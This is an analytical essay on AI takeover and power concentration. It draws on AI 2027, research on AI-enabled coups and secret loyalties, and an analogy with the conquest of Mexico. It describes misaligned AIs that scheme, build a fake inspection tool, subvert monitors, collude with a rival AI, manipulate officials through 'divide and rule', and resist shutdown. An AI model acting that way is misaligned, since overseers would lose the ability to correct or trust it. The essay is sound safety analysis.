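OpenBrain loses its decisive advantage gradually, between November 2027 and the middle of 2028. The crucial step is losing the ability to switch Agent-5 off, which *AI 2027* doesn't date exactly. The October vote is a mistake, but people are still in charge when they make it. In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. In November, Agent-4 gets its way about whom Agent-5 should serve, and OpenBrain doesn't know there is a disagreement.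 Yet in December Agent-5 still avoids an open coup because people could probably switch it off. The scenario describes December as probably the last month in which humanity had a plausible chance of controlling its future. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring system.

The staff don't notice the change. OpenBrain's leaders think they are winning a race, and in 2028 most of them would sincerely say they are in control. Officials who use Agent-5 for hours every day can't imagine working without it. Some safety researchers outside the company admit that they were wrong to predict disaster, while others remain suspicious but can only repeat arguments that sound like conspiracy theories. Agent-5 has built a fake tool for inspecting AI systems, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

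Agent-5 doesn't immediately gain a decisive strategic advantage, because DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, understands what Agent-5 is doing and has a large military build-up behind it. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. At this point OpenBrain has lost control and no single AI could dominate the world, although the two acting together perhaps could. They then propose that both countries replace them with Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but really serves its two predecessors. Consensus-1 has no rival, so it is the first single system in the story that clearly holds the advantage, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

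Kokotajlo and colleagues chose each of these events, so the story shows how the premises could come true but is little evidence that they will. The race ending requires the monitors to fail, the committee to trust misleading evidence and the rival AI to prefer a deal. But OpenBrain may do better in the story than a real company would. *AI 2027* notes that a real company could very plausibly fail to catch Agent-4's scheming at all.

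### Objections and replies

Developers may be able to correct a system whose goals have gone wrong. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its overseers can read its thoughts and would notice any serious plotting. It therefore satisfies premise 2 but not premise 3, and people remain in charge.

This safety comes with slower progress. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, while Safer-1 makes it barely 20 times faster, and DeepCent hasn't slowed down. A company in this position would need either a large lead or help from its government. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* guessed that takeover would be a third as likely if researchers had three years to work with near-human systems before these became obviously superintelligent. Carlsmith also hopes that weaker AI systems will help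 people improve alignment, monitoring and security. But Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with space missions suggests that methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on the first one that could take over.

A second objection is that training may produce acceptable goals. Even if most possible goals would be dangerous in a powerful AI, developers don't pick goals at random. Carlsmith cites a comparison by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect that a manufacturer's car won't work. The usual reply is that developers select for behaviour that looks right to them, and a system can learn to look honest without being honest, as Agent-4 does. Carlsmith thinks it is an open empirical question whether developers can select well enough.

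They may not need to do it perfectly. When takeover is difficult, a rough but strong aversion to deceit could be enough to prevent an attempt, as in the calculation above. That is a good reason to doubt that the argument applies to moderately powerful systems, but a weaker reason to doubt that it applies to a system that could take over easily by many routes.

People who make this argument also tend to treat "the AI" as one party, although a company might run hundreds of thousands of copies. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain turns off the memory that the copies share and questions isolated versions of the model separately. These versions all give the same simple excuse for hiding their research, but contradict one another when asked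 for details. So people can take away much of the power of a group of AI systems by cutting its communications, if they act in time. In the race ending, however, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 soon work together as a nearly perfect "hive mind".

Finally, rival systems might check each other. OpenBrain dominated the American race in the earlier scenario, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives it two American competitors only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A lead that short might not be decisive. Bales adds that if no AI system has a decisive advantage, people may be able to ally with some systems against others, which would make an attack riskier for any one system.

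But rivals can also make deals, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the race ending of AI 2027. Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing any one AI from gaining a decisive advantage than about preventing several with different values from taking over together. Competition between AI systems might therefore keep any one of them from holding the advantage alone and still leave people with no say. To have a say, people would need something the AIs wanted or feared, such as control of the AIs' power supply.

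### What the argument needs and what would refute it

The misalignment argument depends on conditions that the power-concentration argument doesn't. The AI must have unintended goals, those goals must make a takeover worth attempting, and everyone who might correct the AI must fail. If the power is spread across several systems, enough of them must also cooperate.

Refuting the misalignment argument wouldn't show that superintelligence was safe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system goes rogue.

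The argument would fail if AI progress levelled off before any system could overpower human opposition, or if defences improved just as quickly. It would also fail if researchers could reliably verify a system's goals and found that they matched what the developers intended. Good behaviour wouldn't be enough to show this, because a system could behave well whenever it recognises a test, as Agent-4 does. A more informative experiment would be to deliberately train models with hidden bad goals and see whether a separate team could find and remove those goals. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team tries something similar and finds fairly clear evidence that its methods wouldn't work. Repeated success with increasingly capable models would count against premises 2 and 3, although researchers would still have to show that the results applied to systems that could take over.

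Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is easier to refute in principle because it allows no exceptions. A single superintelligence built with current techniques that stayed under human control permanently would disprove it, but finding out would mean building one. *Book Review* instead makes the weaker claim that everyone would "probably" die, which one such success might not disprove.

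## The case that developers or a state would hold it

If alignment works, a superintelligent system does what its principal wants, and the advantage could belong to whoever that principal is. The argument for a human holder therefore has different premises from the argument for an AI holder:

1. An AI system becomes able to overpower everyone who opposes it.
2. The system reliably obeys one person or a small group.
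3. Nobody else can stop that group by withholding their labour, building an equally capable system or taking this one away.
4. The advantage therefore belongs to the group.

Both arguments share premise 1, and successful alignment would help make premise 2 true. Premise 3 is the hardest to imagine, because every ruler so far has needed other people's labour.

### Why rulers have needed other people

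Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this dependence spreads power through a society, because the people a ruler needs can refuse to cooperate.

In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals showed the public what Nixon was doing and increased the political damage to him.

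Military coups also depend on other people, though less obviously. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. The plotters needed little active support, but they needed the rest of the army not to intervene, and they often achieved this by making their success look inevitable.

AI labour could remove this dependence. A leader could plan a coup without recruiting anyone who might talk, and use robots in place of soldiers who might disobey. If the public went on strike afterwards, AI workers could keep the ministries and power stations running. The new ruler could then discard the allies who had helped. With only obedient machines as helpers, the ruler wouldn't have to reassure anyone who feared being shut out next, as each of Bostrom's conspirators did.

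Citizens could also lose their influence as taxpayers. Governments funded by natural resources are often less accountable than those that rely on taxes, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that revenue from AI companies could have a similar effect.

### How many workers an AI company could have

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between one million and 10 billion AI systems, each doing as much thinking as a person. They divide the computing power the company might have by the computing power of a human brain:

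copies = (chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity used) ÷ operations per brain per second

The hardware estimate uses a projection by the research institute Epoch AI, in which the largest company would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and is assumed to run at 40 per cent of capacity, for a total of roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which is why the answer has such a wide range.

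The calculation assumes that AI gets as much useful thought out of each operation as a brain does, and that the company uses all its chips to run copies. Davidson and colleagues think the figure is more likely to be near the upper end of the range or above it, because AI systems would help make AI more efficient. The copies could also think faster than people, but the same chips could then run fewer of them.

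An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while an average American works about 1,800. Adjusting for this gives the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, so the AI workforce could be between a quarter of that size and 2,500 times that size. Even at the bottom of the range, a company could have more AI workers than there are human experts in a single field, such as cyber offence, but not in every field at once.

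Guarding a palace or running a factory takes physical work as well as thinking. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. But matching people at all manual tasks would require much better robots.

### Workforces loyal to one leader

The size of the workforce matters less than whom it obeys. Davidson and colleagues call AI systems "singularly loyal" if they obey just one person or a small group, and this loyalty can be completely open. The researchers don't expect such loyalty by default, since there will probably be strong pressure for AI in government and the armed forces to follow the law, but they give several reasons it might happen anyway.

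In one of their examples, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush to deploy them, nobody decides which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order that helped him seize power. He need not have been planning a coup when he asked for their obedience, because leaders have ordinary reasons to want subordinates who follow orders.

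It is also not obvious what the robots should do instead. In a constitutional crisis, two branches of government might each claim the law was on their side, and a robot would have to follow one of them. It would probably also have less information about the situation than a human officer, so it would be easier to mislead about recent events.

A far-sighted leader might decide against loyal machines, since the next leader would inherit them. George Washington declined to seek a third term, and most later US presidents followed his example. But such restraint would have to last through wars and other emergencies, when leaders have the best excuse for demanding obedience.

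If these robots decided who ruled the country, the head of state would be in charge, even if a private company had built them. The company would be in charge only if it had kept a way to make the robots obey it instead.

### Secret loyalties

A company could secretly keep such a hold over its products. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing about the loyalty. Someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which distinguishes it from a hidden goal that arises by accident in training, although the two may look the same from outside.

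A secretly loyal AI seems to serve one principal but actually serves another, who might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, includes the developer among those who may not know about the secret loyalty. The company might therefore be a victim even if one of its own executives was responsible.

Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions, which Kwon and colleagues explain in their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. Action breadth is how far the model uses its own judgement about what to do, instead of taking an action that somebody specified in advance. Suppose a bank's AI adviser is secretly loyal to a fund manager:

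| | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a customer uses a certain phrase, it recommends the manager's fund | When a customer uses a certain phrase, it helps the manager in whatever way seems best |
| **Broad activation** | It looks for a good moment in every conversation, but only ever recommends the fund | It looks for opportunities in every conversation and chooses how to use them |

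A loyalty that was narrow in both respects could do serious damage but would probably not be enough to take over a country. Whoever created it would have to predict the right moment and the right action, perhaps years ahead. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for systems that serve their real principal flexibly and reliably. Researchers have built only narrow versions so far, and Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods could produce broader ones.

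Secret loyalties would make it much harder to tell who was in charge. A board could dismiss a chief executive and take away her passwords, but the company's AI might keep working for her. If that AI designed its successors, they could inherit the loyalty, and some might end up in the armed forces. This is why Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives. They accept that detection methods will also improve, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or may not get to see how it trained the model.

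### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

An AI that would help anyone with access is enough to give a small group an overwhelming advantage, as long as nobody outside the group has access to it or to anything comparable. The AI doesn't need any special loyalty to that group.

Very few organisations can afford to develop the most advanced AI, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number further. AI that can do AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one. Within the leading project, executives or officials could restrict the best model to themselves, perhaps for good security reasons.

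Davidson and colleagues describe several ways of turning this access into political power. In one scenario, a government centralises AI development and a few senior officials, including the president, keep the most advanced hacking abilities to themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he breaks into the army's robots, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. In another scenario, which doesn't require any military AI at the start, a company automates its own research and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots make an army of small drones.

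Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse. A president could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army without alarming anyone, and an executive could use it to hide a secret loyalty too well for outside experts to find.

Merging the leading companies into one national project would increase all these risks. No outside AI would be good enough to audit or monitor the project's systems, and the whole government would depend on a single supplier. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a merger could reduce other dangers. The project would be under less pressure to race, and it could spend more on safety and on preventing thieves, or the AI itself, from copying the model. A merger might therefore lower the chance that an AI would gain the advantage but raise the chance that a few people would.

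### Who "the developer" is

Davidson and colleagues say that AI project leaders, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Other people in the same organisations may be able to stop them.

| Party | What gives it power | What could take that power away |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Directs the AI workforce and may use models that nobody else can | The board dismisses her, or the government takes over the project |
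| Board | Can question and replace the chief executive | It learns only what the executive and her AI choose to report |
| Staff | Can refuse to do something, or tell outsiders about it | AI takes over their work |
| Armed forces and security services | Have weapons and access to secret cyber tools | They rely on AI that they can't inspect |
| Head of state | Commands the forces and has legal powers over companies | The forces' AI obeys somebody else, or other branches of government intervene |

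A chief executive has the best models but no army, and the head of state who commands the army may depend on a company for the models. This division is an important safeguard, and each of the three risk factors could undermine it. For example, weapons secretly loyal to the executive would give them an army, and a nationalised AI project would give the head of state the models.

People in the industry have long understood that one person might hold the advantage. Emails that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman show that OpenAI's founders discussed the risk of an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person would rule using artificial general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, warned another founder against a structure that would let that founder become a dictator if he chose to.

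### The committee and the chief executive

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a committee gains the power that a dictator would have. The US government partly nationalises OpenBrain before it is too late to regain control, and the company's chief executive becomes one of several members of the committee that oversees its AI. If the AI faithfully serves the committee, the committee holds whatever advantage the AI confers. Most of the government, most of OpenBrain's staff and nearly all the American public have no direct say.

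This ending is much better than the one in which AI kills almost everyone, but the scenario still describes the extreme concentration of power in the committee as "less-than-desirable". The conspirators' problem arises here too, because a majority of six could in principle vote to exclude the other four members.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* retells the story with a different holder. It makes four assumptions:

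- Developers solve alignment in time, so the best AI systems have the goals that somebody intended.
- Checking an AI's goals is harder than setting them, so nobody notices what has happened.
- One company, in one country, has a commanding lead.
- The company's chief executive wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

The scenario acknowledges that its first two assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to see how people who can't tell what goals an AI has could be sure of giving it the right ones. It reports that both views are fairly common at leading AI companies, but that safety researchers at the frontier tend to be more pessimistic about the first. It leaves readers to judge how plausible the ambitious executive is.

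In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive believes AI could cure cancer and perhaps end death. He also likes being in control, and he expects the government to push him aside once it understands what his company is building. In August he orders a private copy of the company's AI to make the next model, Agent-4, secretly loyal to him. A few compliant employees help him without knowing what the help is for. He tells himself he can decide later whether to use the model.

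The government then sets up its oversight committee and takes away his special access. Formally, he has lost most of his influence, but Agent-4 is secretly working for him. When other committee members think about seizing more power, it talks them out of it. In early 2028 the president hands the computing power of rival American companies to OpenBrain. The rivals' AI systems inspect OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-5, and find nothing wrong, so the government dismisses the rivals' suspicions as envy.

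By the end of 2028, Agent-5 is everywhere in the economy, has left hidden flaws in the army's autonomous weapons and has made the executive enormously popular. One of his allies wins the presidency. The executive rules from behind the scenes like a shogun, without bothering to stage a coup, while the president keeps the title and the ceremonies.

Applying the four questions dates his victory to August 2027, well before anyone else could have noticed it. From then on, his aims would prevail in any disagreement with the committee. The other members could outvote him, but they couldn't make the AI obey them and didn't know they needed to replace it.

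Yet he may never gain a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defines it, because China has its own superintelligent AI, weaker than Agent-5, and the two countries divide Earth and space into spheres of influence. According to the authors' note, a complete world takeover might be likelier if Agent-5 were much more powerful than the Chinese system and defence were not much easier than attack. He would also have to neutralise China's AI project and its nuclear weapons, so controlling the leading country's AI would not be enough.

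### Whether a country should race for the advantage

The usual argument for racing to build superintelligence is that the first country to build it would hold a decisive military advantage, so the United States should build it before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who had superintelligence would completely dominate those who didn't. The same year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

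In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the argument's assumptions but try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. One assumption is that superintelligence would arrive so suddenly, and be so powerful, that it could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Otherwise, rivals could catch up or threaten retaliation. The other is that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival.

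On these assumptions, other nuclear powers would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres before the project was finished. A limited attack could seem less dangerous to them than permanent inferiority. The United States could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't understand superintelligence, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could also try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think that is probably impossible on this scale. Or the rivals might not attack because they expected to win the race themselves, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

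Even if the country finishes first, a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that, in theory, the risk is greatest during the sudden progress that a decisive advantage requires. If the country keeps control, the few people who direct the system gain unprecedented power at home and abroad. A race makes this worse because haste and secrecy leave little room for public debate.

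Who holds the advantage depends on which danger occurs. A war might leave nobody with it, a loss of control would give it to the AI, and a concentration of power would give it to a handful of officials or executives. In that last case, "America won" would describe only where the data centres were, since those few people, rather than the country, would be in charge.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is whether a country would prefer to race alone or for everyone to hold back. The numbers below are only an illustration, with 4 as the best outcome for a country and 1 as the worst:

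| The country's choice | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** hold back | 3 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** race | 4 | 2 |
| **Trust dilemma:** hold back | 4 | 1 |
| **Trust dilemma:** race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always better, whatever the rival does. In the trust dilemma, it depends on p, the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is better if:

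4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 1/2. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections that reassured each side could therefore prevent a race, whereas reassurance alone would not prevent one in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

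One weakness in this case for cooperation is that companies may use the same chips and methods for a superintelligence project and for civilian AI, though Katzke and Futerman say that inspectors could easily distinguish the two. Claude Gov, the model in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, was a version of a commercial product.

The table also treats the country as a single actor. A president who expected to control the superintelligence personally might prefer winning a race over mutual restraint, even if most citizens would prefer restraint. The president would then act as if the country faced a prisoner's dilemma, when it actually faced a trust dilemma.

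### Whether the winning state would control its AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are also wary of an all-out race, but their argument starts from how rivals would respond to it. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang a founder of the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its adversaries in most respects but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could make those weapons useless, for example by tracking every submarine or intercepting every missile, and would have its rivals at its mercy. A strategic monopoly is very close to a decisive strategic advantage held by a state.

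In their account, a state that rushes for superiority might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or it might succeed in "producing and controlling" a highly capable AI and so threaten its rivals' survival. The state holds the advantage only in the second case. But they also compare a nation with "sole possession" of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. This comparison works only if the nation controls the superintelligence, which, unlike the conquistadors' horses and guns, might have plans of its own.

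Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres, because they would be in danger whether the AI or the state ended up with the advantage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Unlike its rivals, a state considering a race needs to know which of the two would hold the advantage, because it would gain nothing from building a system that overthrew it.

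People disagree about whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several conflicting views of the proposal, and warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Reliable sabotage would stop any state from getting far enough ahead to hold a decisive advantage, but sabotage that worked only against weaker or less secretive states might help one state to win.

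### Rivals, institutions, staff and failed alignment

Competition is perhaps the most obvious obstacle to people holding a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario gives OpenBrain a lead of three to six months over its American rivals, says a takeover would be harder if several teams stayed close together. Davidson and colleagues think a serious risk would remain even then. A president with a loyal robot army could seize power at home however many AI companies there were, because their models wouldn't be in the robots. But to dominate the world, he would also need a lead over other countries. Davidson and colleagues suggest a state could extend such a lead by preventing others from developing powerful AI, inventing new weapons or sustaining much faster economic growth. Close foreign rivals are therefore a better defence against world domination than against a coup in one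 country.

Courts, legislatures and boards are another obstacle, but their decisions take effect only if somebody carries them out. If that job falls to machines loyal to the president, a court can do little more than object. These institutions are most effective as a check early on, while people still do most of the work. AI Futures Project believes that a sufficiently concerned government could stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. The oversight committee in its scenario fails because it is set up a few months too late.

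Employees might refuse to take part in a takeover. This is a strong objection as long as the company needs them, and a takeover might never happen if safeguards were in place before it stopped needing them. In the chief executive's scenario, hundreds of thousands of AI coders had already replaced most of the people who might have noticed. Some employees might also be willing accomplices. The paper also describes a version with several loyal lieutenants and suggests it could be more likely to succeed, although extra people would be less necessary once AI could do the work.

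Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and a ruler might find a million AI soldiers trained this way harder to corrupt than human ones. But the developers would have chosen what the soldiers refuse to do, and might be able to change it. Davidson and colleagues point out that even a committee set up to interpret the AIs' rules could stage a coup if every AI deferred to it.

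Failed alignment would defeat premise 2, but it might not prevent a coup. People would be unlikely to rely on an obviously misaligned system, but one that was only pretending to be loyal could still help them seize power. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup might succeed for a while, until the system took power itself.

The scenario expresses the hope that this possibility will deter people from trying. To try, a chief executive who couldn't inspect his AI's goals would have to be unreasonably confident that it was loyal to him. The risk would deter a cautious person more than a reckless one, and it would deter hardly anyone if only the people running the project had a method for checking an AI's goals.

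## Coalitions of humans and AI systems

A person who wants to seize power may not have a perfectly obedient AI, and a misaligned AI may need things that only people can provide. Each would then have a reason to look for partners. People can contribute legal authority, physical force, labour and access to data centres. An AI system can plan, hack and do the work of thousands of officials or engineers.

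### Who recruits whom

Sometimes people recruit the AI. A general might use an AI system to plan a coup and run the ministries afterwards. The two form a coalition only if the system has aims of its own and could refuse to help him.

In other cases the AI recruits the people. A misaligned system that can't get into a locked building might get a technician to go in by paying him, blackmailing him, or persuading him that he is serving a good cause. He may not know that he is working for an AI. If the AI could use any of a hundred other technicians instead, he has no influence over the plan and is hardly a partner.

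In an open bargain, by contrast, each side knows that the other has its own aims. For example, a government might offer a misaligned AI some computing power to use as it likes, in return for medical research and warnings about other dangerous systems. Such a bargain could prevent a takeover.

One of these arrangements can turn into another. The general may start with a system that seems obedient, discover that it has goals of its own, and decide to bargain with it because he now depends on it. The system has even more bargaining power if it could help his rival instead, as in the power-index example, where the AI's score doubled once it needed only one of its two possible partners.

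### Divide and rule

In an online discussion of his and his colleagues' research on coups, Tom Davidson called "divide and rule" a classic strategy for a misaligned AI, in which the AI gains influence by offering greedy people opportunities to gain power.

Suppose such an AI manages supplies for a defence ministry. It shows a deputy minister how to discredit his boss. Once he has his boss's job, he cancels the outside audits of the AI, because auditors might find out how he got it. The AI now decides which units get new equipment, so a general who wants a larger command gives it access to his drones in exchange for better supplies. Neither man intends to put an AI in charge of the country. Each gives up a safeguard that protected everyone to get something he wants, and can tell himself that a rival would have accepted the same offer.

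Davidson thinks people who attempt a takeover would greatly increase the danger from misaligned AI. They might train a system to hide its loyalties and deceive auditors, or carry out plans they don't fully understand and nobody else has checked. Another participant in the discussion added that a coup leader can't easily use people to control his AI, because most people oppose what he is doing. He might end up as a figurehead the AI uses to deal with other countries.

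The strategy is also risky for the AI. If it approaches the wrong person, she may report it, and its developers may shut it down or retrain it. A partner could also accept the promotion and then restore the audits. The AI can reduce these risks by making its offers look like ordinary advice, but this works less well where an official can't gain much by breaking the rules. Davidson therefore expects divide and rule to be harder when there are proper processes to prevent people from seeking power illegitimately.

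People can also side with a model that has offered them nothing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, but removed it again in February 2026 despite further protests.

This campaign proves very little about AI takeover. There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned it, and customers often protest when a company discontinues a product they like. OpenAI also kept control of the final decision. At most, the campaign shows that some people will pressure a company to keep a particular model running, which might help a model that had aims of its own.

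### The conquest of Mexico

Davidson believes that the conquistadors, the Spanish soldiers who conquered much of the Americas, also used divide and rule. In this analogy, the Spaniards stand for the misaligned AI, and the local rulers who joined them stand for ambitious people.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. Kokotajlo reports in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that by the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Spaniards therefore made up about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of their own side.

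Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian, but historians agree with him about the importance of these warriors. In *The Native Conquistador*, Brian, Benton and García Loaeza (2015) conclude that native allies made the conquest possible. The exact number of allies is uncertain, partly because everyone who wrote about the war had something to gain. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, Spanish accounts deliberately understated the native forces, while the people of the city-state of Tlaxcala claimed to have saved Cortés during the siege.

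The allies had their own reasons for fighting. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztec Empire for decades and saw a chance to defeat it. Tetzcoco, one of the three cities that had founded the empire, is the closest match to Davidson's argument. Brian and colleagues explain that its ruler fled to Tenochtitlan when the Spaniards approached. Cortés installed the ruler's younger half-brother, Tecocoltzin, in his place, and Tecocoltzin then urged his vassals and brothers to join the attack. This gave Cortés soldiers from a city that had been one of Tenochtitlan's strongest supporters.

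Power went to the Spanish Crown rather than to Cortés or the allies, although the Crown had supplied few of the soldiers and had not authorised the invasion. Cortés wanted to be governor, but the king gave him a title and grants of native labour and kept him out of any influential government post.

The archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that a victorious city in the region normally taxed its subjects but left them to manage their own politics and religion. The allies had expected the same from Spain, but it was beginning to impose direct control. Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke the treaties they had signed. Carballo's account of Tlaxcala is more mixed, because its people continued to fight in Spanish conquests and argued for the rest of the century for semi-autonomy as an "Indian Republic". Other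 allies complained that Tlaxcala had done better than they had. By 1560 the leaders of one such ally, Huexotzinco, could do little more than write to the king that their own services deserved lower taxes.

The conquest therefore supports part of Davidson's argument. A small outside group can gain power by joining existing conflicts, and the people who do most of the fighting may have little control over the result. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. He suggests that an AI takeover might likewise pit people against other people who have AI advisers, and that the advisers might become the real rulers by the end.

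The analogy is weaker as a guide to whether an AI could do this. The Tlaxcalans hadn't created the Spaniards and couldn't inspect, retrain or switch off their new partners. Spain was also across an ocean, where no ally could threaten it, whereas a misaligned AI would start on computers that people own.

Kokotajlo argues that smallpox had fairly little to do with the victory, because it arrived after Cortés first fled Tenochtitlan and killed his allies as well as his enemies. One reader of his essay considered disease critical. Kokotajlo accepts that it may have helped the Spaniards dominate their allies afterwards, and that it later left too few native people to compete with the settlers. If so, the allies lost much of their bargaining power because of an epidemic, and epidemics have no obvious counterpart in the case of AI.

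The analogy is too reassuring in one respect. The Spaniards initially left many local rulers in place and relied on native labour and tribute, so they had a reason to keep some of their promises. An AI with enough robots might not need people, and so might have no such reason.

Cortés had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, so an Aztec ruler might have tried to ally with one group of Spaniards against the other. Kokotajlo thinks local rulers didn't divide the Spaniards partly because the conquistadors were better at diplomacy, but mostly because they were united in the ways that mattered. AI systems from rival companies might not be as united, and people could then divide and rule them by offering one system a reward for exposing another.

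### Why promises to share power break down

Tlaxcala helped Spain before receiving most of its reward, and by the time Spain decided how to treat its allies, it needed them less. This is a commitment problem. A promise to share power is credible only while each side can punish the other for breaking it, and the agreement itself may remove that ability.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) analyses conflict between people and AI systems. In one example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of the world's resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 per cent from fighting, and would prefer any peaceful split that gave it more.

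Now suppose, as an extension of their example, that the AI gets stronger and its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent.

| | AI's chance of winning | What the AI can expect from war | What people can expect from war | Peaceful shares for the AI that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 50% | 40% | 40% | Between 40% and 60% |
| **Later** | 90% | 72% | 8% | Between 72% and 92% |

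An agreement to divide everything equally would work now. Later, the AI could expect to get 72 per cent by going to war but only 50 per cent under the agreement, so it would demand new terms or attack. This could happen even if its earlier promise was sincere, because people could no longer make the AI worse off for breaking it.

People can foresee that once the AI is stronger, they will get 28 per cent at best. A war now would give them an expected 40 per cent, so they might attack first. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian's explanation of the war between Athens and Sparta. People would have a reason to wait if peace made everyone richer, but with these numbers total resources would have to grow by about 43 per cent (40 ÷ 28 ≈ 1.43) before 28 per cent of the new total was worth more than 40 per cent of the old one. This calculation ignores anything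 people gained while they waited.

The same problem arises inside a group seizing power, because a smaller group of insiders may later shut out the rest, as Bostrom's conspirators fear. If the group includes an AI, it can shrink until only the AI is left. Suppose an executive, a general and an AI take over a country together. The executive needs the general until robots can replace his soldiers, and the AI needs the executive until it can run the company's data centres without her. The general should therefore expect to be shut out first, followed by the executive.

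If they all understand this, the coup may never start. But each may expect to be the last one left, or believe that the AI is only a tool. They could also try to stay useful, for example by giving the general the only means of disabling the robots. That would work only as long as the AI couldn't get round it, and the AI would have a strong reason to try.

### Many small contracts instead of one large promise

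The law might not be able to make such promises credible. Salib and Goldstein conclude that nobody could enforce an agreement in which an AI and a company promise not to harm each other. If the AI broke the agreement by overthrowing humanity, there would be no court left in which to sue it. A legal right for AI systems not to be deleted wouldn't be reliable either. It would stop people from deleting systems they wanted to delete, so the systems would expect people to repeal it eventually.

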